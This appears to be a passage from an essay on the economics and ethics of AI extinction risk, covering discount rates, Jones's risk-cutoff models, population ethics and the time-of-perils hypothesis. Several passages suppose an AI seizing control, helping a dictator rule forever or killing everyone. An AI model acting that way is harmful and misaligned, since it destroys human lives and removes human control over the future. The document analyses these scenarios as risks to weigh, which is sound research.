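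Beard and Kaczmarek offer a different defence. They imagine miners trapped in two shafts joined by a tunnel that people can pass through only from the first to the second. Rescuers in the first shaft can help anyone, while rescuers in the second can help only the miners there. If everyone gave all the miners equal attention, those in the second shaft would get more help, so rescuers in the first should favour the miners in their own shaft. Present people are like the miners in the first shaft, because nobody in the future can come back to help them.

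This may be a fair way to divide ordinary burdens between generations. It is much less persuasive when the danger is extinction, because then nobody will be in the second shaft to carry out a rescue. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves conclude that pure time preference barely weakens the case for preventing extinction, since it reduces our reasons to make small improvements to the future much more than our reasons to make sure there is one. They are right that extinction remains very bad at any moderate discount rate, but whether the reduction is small depends on what we would give up to prevent extinction. At a rate of 1% a year, an endless steady future is worth as much as 100 years of the present. That is enough to justify a small sacrifice, but it may not be enough to justify giving up the end of disease.

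### How much should we save?

Arrow's best-known defence of discounting is that without it, morality would demand too much of us. Suppose that people alive today can make an investment that pays a little to every later generation forever. Without a discount, any sacrifice seems worthwhile, because a tiny gain to each of infinitely many generations adds up to an infinite total. However much we invest, we ought to invest more, as long as we have something left to live on. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

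Ramsey's own numbers show the problem. His rule for an undiscounted future is

saving × value of an extra pound spent = best possible utility − utility now.

In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year should save £300 and live on £200. Spending £200 gives it a utility of 3, out of a possible 8, and an extra pound of spending would add 1/60. Saving £300 balances the equation because the amount saved times the utility of an extra pound (300 × 1/60 = 5) equals the shortfall from the best possible utility (8 − 3 = 5). Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

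A positive ρ is only one way to lower the share of income people should save. In a simple model where savings earn a constant return r and nothing else makes people richer, that share is (1 − ρ/r)/γ. With a 5% return, γ = 2 and ρ = 0, people should save half their income. Raising ρ to 1% lowers this to 40%, while keeping ρ at zero and raising γ to 3 lowers it to a third. Technological progress can also make saving less urgent, because future people will be richer whether or not we save.

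We can also limit the sacrifice directly, by saying that morality doesn't require people to give up most of what they have for others. That would protect the present generation without making anyone's pain matter less because of when it happens. It would also let us distinguish heavy sacrifices from light ones. Living on two-fifths of our income for life is a very heavy burden, but waiting a few years for a technology may be a light one, at least for people healthy enough to wait.

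### What the two professions recommend

Surveys give some idea of how common each view is. In 2014, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues contacted 627 economists who had published on discounting and received 197 usable replies (*Discounting disentangled*, 2018). They asked which rate, after inflation, an international organisation should use for projects lasting more than a century. In 2016 and 2017, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to 46 philosophers (*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, 2023). Twenty-nine replied, but only 15 gave any numbers.

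| Question | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall discount rate, median | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Overall discount rate, mean | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Pure time preference, median | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Utility curvature (γ), median | 1 | 1.25 |
| Weight for ethics instead of market returns, median | 70% | 80% |
| Number who answered each question | 173–182 | 10–14 |

More than three-quarters of the economists found a 2% rate acceptable, as did all but one of the philosophers who gave a range. If consumption grows by 1.6% a year, the economists' median forecast, their median values give a rate of 0.5 + 1 × 1.6, or 2.1%. The philosophers' values give 0.075 + 1.25 × 1.6, which is also about 2.1%. The philosophers give more weight to later welfare but less to extra consumption for people who will be richer, and these differences roughly cancel. When Nesje and colleagues put both sets of values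 into an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model, the recommended price of a ton of carbon dioxide in 2020 was $219 for the philosophers and $227 for the economists.

In the surveys, economists' most common answer for pure time preference was zero, and 38% of them gave 0.1% or less, so the results don't support a simple contrast between impatient economists and impartial philosophers. Some economists gave rates as high as 8%, which pulled their mean up to 1.1%. In the torture example, an economist with the median rate of 0.5% would save the two people, while an economist with the mean rate would save the single person.

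The agreement on 2% is also less firm than it looks. Only 11 philosophers answered, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference in overall rates. Most of the philosophers who replied commented on the question, and several rejected the whole framework in favour of rights, duties or limits on the damage one generation may do to another. Many economists didn't apply the simple Ramsey rule either, often because uncertainty about growth is a reason to save more and so to use a lower rate. Some respondents in both groups also used ρ to allow for catastrophes (one economist suggested "0.2% or so"), so not every positive answer shows a belief that later welfare matters less.

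The disagreement between economists and philosophers cancels out in climate policy, where ρ and γ enter as a single sum, but it does not cancel out for AI, where they enter differently. A steady future is worth 200 years of the present at the economists' median ρ and about 1,300 years at the philosophers' median.

### Why the rate cancels in Jones's simple model

In Jones's simple model, where a planner decides how many years to run AI, valuing the future more does not lead the planner to accept less risk. With γ = 2, annual growth of 10% and an annual extinction risk of 1%, the planner stops when people are 57% richer than today, whether the discount rate ρ is 0.1% or 5%.

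The reason is that the gain and the possible loss both last forever. Running AI for another year permanently increases everyone's consumption but risks a permanent stream of lives. Each stream is worth 100 times its yearly amount at a ρ of 1%, and 1,000 times at 0.1%. Changing the rate multiplies the gain and the loss by the same number, so it does not change the decision.

The discount rate affects a risk cutoff only when the gains and losses come at different times. They do in Jones's second model, because people in that model also get richer without AI. Using AI makes them richer sooner, while extinction takes away everything that would have followed.

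### What the effective rate contains

In the second model, the planner discounts total welfare at an effective rate of

ρ − birth rate + death rate.

Births lower the discount rate by adding people who can enjoy the future, and deaths raise it by removing people. Jones's 2% includes 1% for deaths, but he gives only the difference between pure time preference, ρ, and the birth rate, so planners with different time preferences can have the same 2% rate. If births balance deaths, ρ is 2%. If there are no births, ρ is only 1%, and the other 1% reflects the gradual death of everyone now alive.

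The effective rate leaves out γg because the model already accounts for growth when it converts consumption into utility. Using a government's 4% discount rate for consumption here would count growth twice and, with γ = 2, raise the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 9.5%.

### How the cutoff falls

Suppose AI brings infinite consumption at once but doesn't lengthen lives. With γ = 2, AI immediately closes the gap between today's utility of 6 and the ceiling of 7, while ordinary growth would shrink that gap by 2% a year. Even with no discounting, the total gain from AI is therefore only 50 units of utility per person, or about seven years of life at the ceiling.

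The value of survival has no such limit. The cutoff is the discounted gain divided by the discounted value of the future that AI would bring:

cutoff = (1/7) × rate / (rate + 2%).

| Effective rate | Years of the present that a steady future is worth | Gain from AI | Value of the future if AI succeeds | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 25 | 350 | 7.1% |
| 0.55% | 182 | 39 | 1,273 | 3.1% |
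| 0.1% | 1,000 | 48 | 7,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 50 | 70,000 | 0.07% |

Jones reports the cutoffs for discount rates of 2% and 0.55%, and the others follow from his formula. As the rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, the gain from AI almost doubles, but the value at stake grows twentyfold. At very low rates, the planner compares about seven good years with the entire future. The result reverses in the versions of the model where AI also lowers mortality.

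A low discount rate leads to caution only if utility has a ceiling that people would approach fairly soon without AI. With γ = 1.01, lowering the effective rate from 2% to 0.1% reduces the cutoff only from 93% to 79%, because the ceiling is far away. A philosopher who rejects pure time preference but thinks that wealth keeps improving life could accept far more risk than an impatient economist who thinks that more wealth soon stops helping.

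In the survey, the median pure time preference was 0.5% among economists and 0.075% among philosophers. If births balance deaths and γ is 2, these rates give cutoffs of 2.9% for the economists and 0.5% for the philosophers. If we also use each group's median γ, the philosophers' cutoff is about 5% and the economists' is 100%, because the economists' median γ of 1 puts no ceiling on utility. Most of that gap comes from γ, on which the survey found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The 100% is also weak evidence of what any of these economists would recommend, since they were answering questions about ordinary growth, not infinite wealth.

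Some differences in ρ may only reflect convention. An economist might set it at 1% to match interest rates, or to stop a model from recommending that people save half their income, without believing that later welfare matters less. In Jones's model with a stable population, using that 1% gives a cutoff of 4.8%. If the same economist would choose 0.1% when asked only about the value of future lives, the cutoff should be 0.7%.

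### A catastrophe within a decade

Discounting matters so much in climate policy partly because the worst damage is a century or more away. Many specialists expect the decisive period for AI to come much sooner. If a catastrophe would happen in ten years, discounting for that delay at 2% a year reduces its weight by only 18%, and at 0.1% by only 1%. Neither reduction changes the cutoff if AI's benefits would begin in the same year, because the gain and the loss shrink equally.

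If an AI catastrophe happened in ten years, it would destroy a future with no fixed end. Valued at the date of the catastrophe, a future of constant welfare is worth 50 years of that welfare at an annual discount rate of 2%, and 1,000 years at 0.1%. An economist using the higher rate and a longtermist using the lower one could therefore agree that the danger is urgent but differ by a factor of 20 on how much would be lost.

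## Population ethics: whether people who never exist are a loss

Someone who rejects pure time preference cares about people in the year 3000 as much as about people today, but can still think that extinction is no loss to people who never come to exist. Whether it is a loss to them is a question for population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be.

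### Parfit's comparison

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. In a population of 8 billion, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people and the larger one only another 80 million. Yet Parfit claimed the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between the smaller war and peace. Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1% would also prevent nearly all of human history.

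If the survivors soon brought the population back to 8 billion, Parfit wouldn't need anything like a billion years, because one or two further generations would contain more lives than the smaller war destroyed. But if the population stayed 99% smaller forever, the smaller war would also prevent 99% of all later lives, and the difference between that war and peace would be 99 times the difference between the two wars. Parfit's claim therefore depends on an ethical premise, that it is a loss when people never exist, and on a factual one, that survivors would repopulate the world.

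### What the main views imply

To set deaths aside, suppose that the 10 billion people of the present generation live out their lives with a welfare of 60 each, where 0 marks the border of a life worth living. They can have no children, leave 90 billion descendants with a welfare of 80 each, or leave 90 billion with a welfare of 20 each. The scores for these three futures under four views are as follows, ignoring everyone who lived earlier. All scores except the averages are in billions.

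| View | What it counts | No descendants | 90 billion at 80 | 90 billion at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Everyone's welfare, added up | 600 | 7,800 | 2,400 |
| Average | Welfare per person who ever lives | 60 | 78 | 24 |
| Critical-level | Each person's welfare minus 30, added up | 300 | 4,800 | −600 |
| Person-affecting | Welfare of people who exist in any case | 600 | 600 | 600 |

On the total view, having no descendants is a great loss in both cases. The same arithmetic leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. In Parfit's original wording, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even if its members had lives barely worth living. For example, 801 billion people at a welfare of 1 would be better than 10 billion at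 80. Some philosophers accept this and attribute our revulsion to bias. Others divide welfare into two parts, so that no quantity of minor pleasures can outweigh the higher goods in a flourishing life.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that the Repugnant Conclusion can bear directly on extinction. Populations of land vertebrates have fallen by 28% on average over about forty years, largely because of humans. If wild animals have lives barely worth living, a world without humans might contain so many more of them that it would be better on the total view. This depends on how well the animals would live and how many there would be, and both are very uncertain.

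The average view counts extinction as a loss only if later people would raise the average. It can also rank creating miserable people above creating a larger number of people with better lives. In the example, adding a billion people at −10 would lower the average from 60 to about 54, while adding 90 billion at 20 would lower it to 24. Greaves calls this ranking the Sadistic Conclusion in *Population axiology*.

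In practice, the average view may give much the same verdicts as its rivals. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that when our choices leave a large enough background population unaffected, many views that don't simply add up welfare rank outcomes as an additive view would. The average view then approximates a critical-level view whose threshold is the background population's average welfare. If we count past animals, which vastly outnumber people, that average could be close to zero, and the average view would treat extinction much as the total view does.

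On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a threshold, here 30. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in its original form, but an enormous population just above the threshold still counts as better than a smaller, much happier one. Raising the threshold makes that easier to accept, because everyone in the enormous population then has a fairly good life. But more lives worth living then count as making the world worse.

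Person-affecting views start from a slogan of the philosopher Jan Narveson, which Greaves quotes: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On such a view, if people stopped having children and nobody died early, the only loss would be any harm to the last generation. A catastrophe would be a loss because it would kill people who already exist. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* makes this point about the 7.6 billion people alive when it was published.

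"Neutral" is hard to define. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a welfare of 5, or the same child with a welfare of 100. If having the child is exactly as good as not having it in both cases, then the two lives must be equally good, which is absurd. The philosopher John Broome used this argument against treating neutrality as equality. A defender of neutrality can reply that the worlds with and without the child are not comparable, so neither is better and they are not equally good.

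One of Mogensen's examples shows a problem with that reply. One person has a welfare of 5. If adding people is neutral, adding a second person with a welfare of 1 doesn't make things worse. Moving both people to 4 is then an improvement, because it raises the total and makes them equal. So a world with two people at 4 is not worse than a world with one person at 5, even though the first person is worse off and the new life was supposed to count for nothing. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out a real harm.

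Many people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it wrong to create miserable ones. This asymmetry seems to make extinction desirable, since some of the billions of future people will surely be miserable and the happiness of the rest won't count in favour of creating them. Mogensen argues that this inference fails because it assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad. Greedy neutrality, the idea that neutral things can cancel out bad ones, is a reason to deny that assumption. But neutral things can cancel out good ones too, so someone who wants humanity to continue for the sake of art or science may find that the neutral lives cancel out that reason as well.

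Several philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that each look compelling. Every view therefore has some implication that is hard to accept, so one such implication is weak evidence against a view. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, consider someone who is uncertain among several views and weights each by how likely it is to be true. As the number of lives at stake grows, the total and critical-level views come to determine the choice, even if the person thinks they are unlikely to be true. This method requires a common scale for comparing the stakes under different views, and a defender of a person-affecting view can reasonably ask what justifies that scale.

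### The longtermist argument from future lives

The claim that it is good for people with good lives to exist is one of four premises in the longtermist argument for reducing extinction risk. The others are that the expected number of future people is vast, that their welfare counts as much as ours, and that we can change the odds that they will exist.

Suppose a policy cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, it saves 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today. If 10¹⁶ people would live in the future provided humanity avoids extinction, it also saves 100 trillion of them on average, more than a million for each living person saved. The table applies the same calculation to scenarios from Greaves and MacAskill, who use them to show how large the future might be.

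| Lives counted | Number | Expected lives saved by a one-point cut |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 80 million |
| Future people on Earth, if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species | 10¹⁴ | 1 trillion |
| Future people in the example | 10¹⁶ | 100 trillion |
| Future lives on Earth, including digital minds | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Future people across the solar system | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

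Greaves and MacAskill can defend a large expected number of future people without being confident that humanity will last, because that number depends heavily on the futures with the most people. A 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number. A 1% chance of a trillion people in every century for 100 million years is enough to bring it to 10¹⁶.

The obvious objection to longtermism is that humanity may keep facing new dangers and so may not have a long future. *High risk, low reward* calculates that with a 20% chance of extinction in every century, the expected future is worth only four centuries like the present one. Birth rates have also fallen below replacement in many countries, which is another reason to doubt that the future will be populous. Longtermists can answer that they need only a small chance of a long and populous future, but the smaller that chance, the more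 their argument depends on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that future welfare counts as much as present welfare. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the argument would fail with even a modest rate of pure time preference, since the number of people in the distant future would then hardly matter.

**Creating good lives is good.** People who hold person-affecting views reject this premise. Others accept it but doubt that future lives will be good. As Mogensen notes, Parfit wrote that our descendants "might" make the future very good, not that they would. Part of the doubt concerns farm animals. American farms raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007, and many people believe that such chickens have lives not worth living.

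Greaves and MacAskill respond with a different example. An AI that seized control might fill the future with other minds, or help a dictator rule an enormous population forever. Work on AI safety would then improve lives in a future that will be populous either way. That is good on most views, including the person-affecting ones that compare two populations by matching up their members. This gives most people a strong reason to care about how AI develops, but it doesn't establish Parfit's claim that human extinction is worse than the deaths it involves.

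Lowering the probability of extinction now has a lasting effect on the distant future, even though most effects of our actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and colleagues compare extinction to a hole on a windy golf green. The wind rolls the ball back and forth, but if the ball drops into the hole, it stays there.

The sizes of such effects are largely guesswork. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe within a century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 1% of that risk, or 0.001 percentage points. If there are 10¹⁴ future people, every $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives. But if both the chance of catastrophe and the share of it removed were 0.001%, $100 would save only a thousandth of a life, less than if it were spent on bednets. They consider that combination unreasonably pessimistic but admit that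 they have no hard evidence to settle the matter.

Their own figures also show how strong the argument remains if only living people count. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting its probability by 0.001 percentage points saves an expected 80,000 present lives, at $12,500 each. That is about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets, so a charity might prefer bednets, but it is roughly a thousandth of what the US government will pay to prevent a death. A person-affecting view therefore doesn't justify a rich country in ignoring a risk of that size.

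Jones's planner can also change the odds much more easily than a charity can, because the planner can remove all the risk from AI by not using it. The choice then depends on how much the planner would give up by doing so.

### Whether survivors would repopulate the world

Parfit's factual premise is partly a matter for economists, because how many children people have depends partly on wages and wealth. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept longtermist ethics for the sake of argument and ask whether standard population models predict a recovery.

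They imagine governments that care only about people now alive and divide a budget among various dangers. Such governments move money towards wherever it saves the most present lives, until an extra dollar saves the same number everywhere. A longtermist with a little money to add should then look for dangers whose effects last. Alexandrie and Eden measure this with the ratio

share of all present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost.

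Disasters can be compared by dividing the share of all present and future lives lost by the share of the current population killed. For extinction this ratio is 1, because both shares are 100%. If a disaster kills a tenth of humanity and the population then recovers, the share of all lives lost is well under a tenth and the ratio is close to zero. If preventing either disaster costs the same per current life saved, preventing extinction is then the better use of the money. If the population never recovers, both shares are a tenth, and preventing the smaller disaster is just as good a use of the money.

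In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land, so the survivors become richer and have more children until the population returns to its old level. This supports Parfit's premise, but few economists think the model describes modern societies, where people have had fewer children as they have become richer. If social norms determine family size instead, the survivors each have as many children as before, and the population stays smaller by the same proportion.

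The economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker developed a third model, in which workers earn higher wages when they are scarce. Higher wages make children more affordable, but they also increase the wages parents give up when they spend time raising children. When Alexandrie and Eden put standard numbers into this model, the population partly recovered from disasters that killed less than about 13% of people. After larger disasters it shrank further, so preventing some of these would do more good per dollar than preventing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on the exact figures.

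A simpler result holds whatever those numbers are. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half of all factories, homes and other capital. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages and decisions about having children don't change. The population stays at half the size it would have been, and the ratio is 1.

Counting future people also raises the estimated value of saving lives today. Alexandrie and Eden propose saving a life with bednets for $5,000 and adding $40,000 of capital, so that the larger population is no poorer per head. If the population then stays larger forever, and the expected number of future people is 10²⁴, each $100 adds about 275 billion lives, roughly a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for preventing pandemics. But on the same assumption about the future, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety is a trillion lives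 per $100, almost four times as many as the bednet proposal.

Nobody should take any of these figures literally. Alexandrie and Eden call the bednet calculation an illustration, and it assumes that one model of how parents behave will hold for as long as humanity exists. A forum post on the later book chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, also objects that in practice one can't buy protection against disasters of only one size. Spending on pandemic preparation, for example, makes mild, severe and fatal pandemics all less likely.

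The result challenges the view that preventing extinction deserves special priority, but it doesn't dispute that extinction would be bad. It also weakens a longtermist's reason for treating a 10% chance of losing a tenth of humanity as less serious than a 1% chance of extinction, because the two risks are equally bad if the population never recovers from the smaller loss.

### How growth models handle population

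An economist who builds a growth model has to choose how the planner measures welfare, and that choice implies a view in population ethics that often goes undiscussed. If N people are alive in a given year and each has utility u, the planner might count that year's welfare as N × u, which is the total view, or as u, which is welfare per head. When N never changes, both measures rank the futures in which humanity survives in the same order, so the choice looks like a matter of convenience.

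How a planner counts people who never exist matters when AI changes the size of the population. Suppose AI doubles the population of every future year without changing anyone's welfare or anything else. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare and gives almost all the weight to the future would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%, while one who uses average welfare would accept none. The second planner also gives AI no credit for longer lives, since average welfare in a year doesn't depend on how long anyone lives.

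Jones's second model adds up the welfare of everyone alive, with discounting, so the extra descendants of longer-lived people could push his cutoff from 52% to 91%. His simplest model has a fixed population, so the question of whether people who never exist are a loss doesn't arise. Bostrom's 2026 calculation explicitly gives later generations no value. Alexandrie and Eden use two of these approaches, with governments that count only present lives and a longtermist who counts all lives.

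An economist's verdict on existential risk can depend on whether the model uses total welfare or welfare per head, and that choice is sometimes only a convention. An economist who uses welfare per head only because it is simpler, and who would be glad to see more happy people, should switch to total welfare. If the economist is indifferent to adding people, welfare per head reflects that value and should stay.

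### A ceiling on consumption but not on people

Economists usually assume a limit to how much money can improve one person's life, but on the total view the trillionth person's life adds as much value as the first person's. A second dinner is worth less to someone who has just eaten, but it isn't worth less to someone else who is hungry, and each new person starts out hungry.

The two assumptions together can make the acceptable risk extremely small. With γ = 2, unlimited wealth would raise the utility of a year of life from 6 to 7. If only people alive now count, and they would otherwise stay at 6, that gain justifies a risk of about 14%. If we also count 10¹⁶ future people who would reach 7 with or without AI, the acceptable risk falls to about one in nine million, because only the 8 billion people alive today would gain from AI, while extinction would eliminate the utility of both groups.

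AI might change how many people ever live, in which case the total view can recommend extreme gambles. Suppose humanity would stay on Earth without AI and have 10¹⁴ descendants, but with AI would settle the solar system and have 10²⁷ if it survived. Using AI would then be better than never using it, even if the chance of survival were only slightly above one in ten trillion. If humanity had a 10% chance of settling the solar system without AI, using AI would still be better at any extinction risk below about 90%.

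Philosophers have also tried limiting how much value population size can add. On the variable value views that Greaves describes, the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by a function of its size that rises ever more slowly towards a limit. This works much like bounded utility, but applies to people instead of dollars, and it prevents numbers from outweighing everything else. But once the population is large, such a view behaves like the average view and leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Limiting the utility of consumption has no such consequence, which may be why economists find their limit easier to accept.

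### The cost of delay

Those enormous cutoffs come from comparing using AI with never using it. Bostrom's 2003 article *Astronomical Waste* explained why the total view can still recommend great caution. He began with an apparent argument for speed. The local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delays settling them.

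Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a million-year delay in colonizing them would use up only a small part of the available time, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that estimate, a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the future's value, so a planner who holds the total view should wait a year to reduce the risk by even one part in a billion.

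He also saw that the answer would differ for someone who counts only existing people, the case he took up in 2026. In his later example, a year's delay is as bad for existing people as 1.25 percentage points of risk, which is over ten million times the equivalent figure on the total view.

On the total view, delaying AI does little harm only if humanity is safe in the meantime. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of extinction from some other cause, such as a war, and that AI would end that risk. A year's delay would then lower humanity's chance of survival by about a tenth of a percentage point, a loss a million times larger than Bostrom's figure. If a pause became a permanent ban, nearly all of the future's value could be lost.

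### Replacement by AI minds

An AI that killed everyone might leave behind artificial minds. Greaves and MacAskill use the word "human" for any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, including digital ones, and note that leading theories of mind allow for conscious machines. Whether such minds would make up for human extinction depends on one's view of population ethics.

On the total view, digital minds could more than make up for the loss of humanity. Greaves and MacAskill's scenario for life on Earth contains ten thousand times as many lives if digital minds are included. If those minds were happy, their welfare would far outweigh the deaths of 8 billion people. Many readers will take that as a reason to reject the total view. Its defenders can answer that it may be wrong to kill people even when doing so would lead to a better outcome.

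On the average view, adding the new minds would be good only if they were happier than average. On a critical-level view, adding a life is good only if its welfare exceeds a threshold. Some digital lives might be very short. The economist Robin Hanson has described a future economy in which copies of minds that exist for minutes or hours do most of the work. Mogensen observes that such lives would probably fall below the threshold, so creating billions of them would be a moral catastrophe even if every one were pleasant.

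On a person-affecting view, the happiness of new minds does not compensate for the deaths of existing people. But the view also implies that replacement would harm nobody if people lived out their lives and had no children. Some philosophers would still object, because they think humanity itself is worth preserving, much as people preserve old buildings or languages. Mogensen describes another position, on which it doesn't matter how much our successors resemble us as long as their values grew out of ours for good reasons. An AI that had seized power would probably not meet that condition, however happy it was.

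Jones's model leaves all this out, because his planner counts only human welfare and assigns zero value to a world without people. The general cutoff formula can include it through E, the value of what follows extinction. In the toy case with a cutoff of 5%, a 50% chance of successors as valuable as a flourishing humanity would raise E from 0 to 50 and double the cutoff to 10%. Successors who suffered would lower the cutoff.

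## Whether risk falls after the dangerous period

There can be 10¹⁶ or more future people only if humanity survives both AI and every later danger. If some other catastrophe would probably kill everyone within a few centuries, surviving AI adds far fewer people. How many fewer depends on how risk changes afterwards.

### The same risk in every century

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works with a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each brings the same probability r of extinction. People who get through this century gain v and then face a future exactly like the one they faced at the start. If W is the value of the future at the start of a century, then

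W = (1 − r) × (v + W), which gives v + W = v/r.

Surviving this century is therefore worth v/r. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is

f × r × v/r = f × v.

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whatever the level of risk. If r is 20%, cutting it by a tenth this century raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If r is 2%, the same cut adds only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

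If the risk of extinction is the same every century, a higher risk doesn't strengthen the case for reducing it and can weaken it, even though people who think extinction is likely usually think that preventing it is especially valuable. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth half a century when r, the risk per century, is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when r is 20%.

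Ten years of life for each of eight billion people is still a great deal, 80 billion years in total. It seems small only compared with longtermist estimates in which future people outnumber the living by a million to one.

Other changes to the model raise the gain less than one might expect. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the gain at 20% risk rises from 0.1 to 0.5 centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only about 0.56 centuries.

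Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to a published estimate for biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one of their models, which assumes that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century and assumes that the spending reduces risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so at this higher cost the spending is only borderline worthwhile.

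### A short dangerous period

The time-of-perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000 centuries, compared with five if the risk stayed at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 2% of 1,000, or 20 centuries, which is 200 times as much as under a constant 20% risk. Under this hypothesis, a higher current risk strengthens the case for prevention because it doesn't shorten the expected future after this century.

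The table gives the value, in centuries like the present one, of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
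| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first row follows from the formula in *High risk, low reward*, and the rest are Thorstad's figures. His text gives 160 centuries for a two-century period followed by 0.1% risk, but his formula and table both give 16. He illustrates the effect of a long dangerous period with the example of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do today, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

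Astronomical value therefore requires a short dangerous period and very low risk afterwards. At ten billion people per century, it would take a million centuries for 10¹⁶ people to live, so the later risk would have to be around one in a million per century. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk would have to be below about two in a million per century.

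### Reasons to expect later safety

People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so they need a reason to think the danger will fall, and Thorstad examines several.

Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would cut the risk a thousandfold. If every country started acting for the whole world, the governments of India and China would have less than seven times as much reason to prevent extinction as they have now, because each country already contains more than 15% of the world's people. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A colony on Mars would be poor protection against a hostile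 superintelligence or a disease that travels with its passengers.

A longtermist can reply that one needn't be confident that risk will fall. Suppose there is a 1% chance that risk drops to one in a million per century after this one and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 200 centuries on average. This result requires some chance that risk is high now and low later. Uncertainty about the level of a constant risk wouldn't produce it, because the gain is f × v at every level. The reply is good if 1% is a reasonable estimate, but little direct evidence supports that figure.

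AI might end the dangerous period. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that it could put civilisation under the control of a single entity capable of managing the other risks. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside, but it matters greatly to the risk cutoff. If risk would stay at 20% per century without AI and fall to 0.1% with it, the future is worth four centuries without AI and 999 with it. The cutoff is then 1 − 4/999, or 99.6%, even if AI brings no other benefit. If the danger would pass without AI after two centuries, the cutoff falls to 36%, the risk humanity would face over those two centuries.

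Later risks act like a discount rate if AI would leave them unchanged. A 20% risk per century is about 0.22% per year. In Jones's model with unlimited wealth, γ = 2, no gain in lifespan, a stable population and no pure time preference, the cutoff for acceptable AI risk is about 1.4% if the later risk is 20% per century and 0.007% if it is 0.1% per century. The time-of-perils hypothesis therefore supports great caution about AI if the dangerous period will end without it, but it supports accepting a high risk from AI if nothing else can end that period.

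### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that acknowledging the risk of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it. In their model, each person faces an annual probability m of dying individually and an annual probability M of dying because humanity goes extinct. Someone who cares only about themselves gives next year's welfare a weight of (1 − m) × (1 − M) and doesn't care which kind of death they face. Someone who cares equally about their descendants, in a stable population, gives it a weight of 1 − M, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

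If such a person raises their estimate of M from 0.1% to 1% a year, the weight they give to welfare 50 years from now falls from 95% to 61%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who take extinction seriously become more impatient and less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction.

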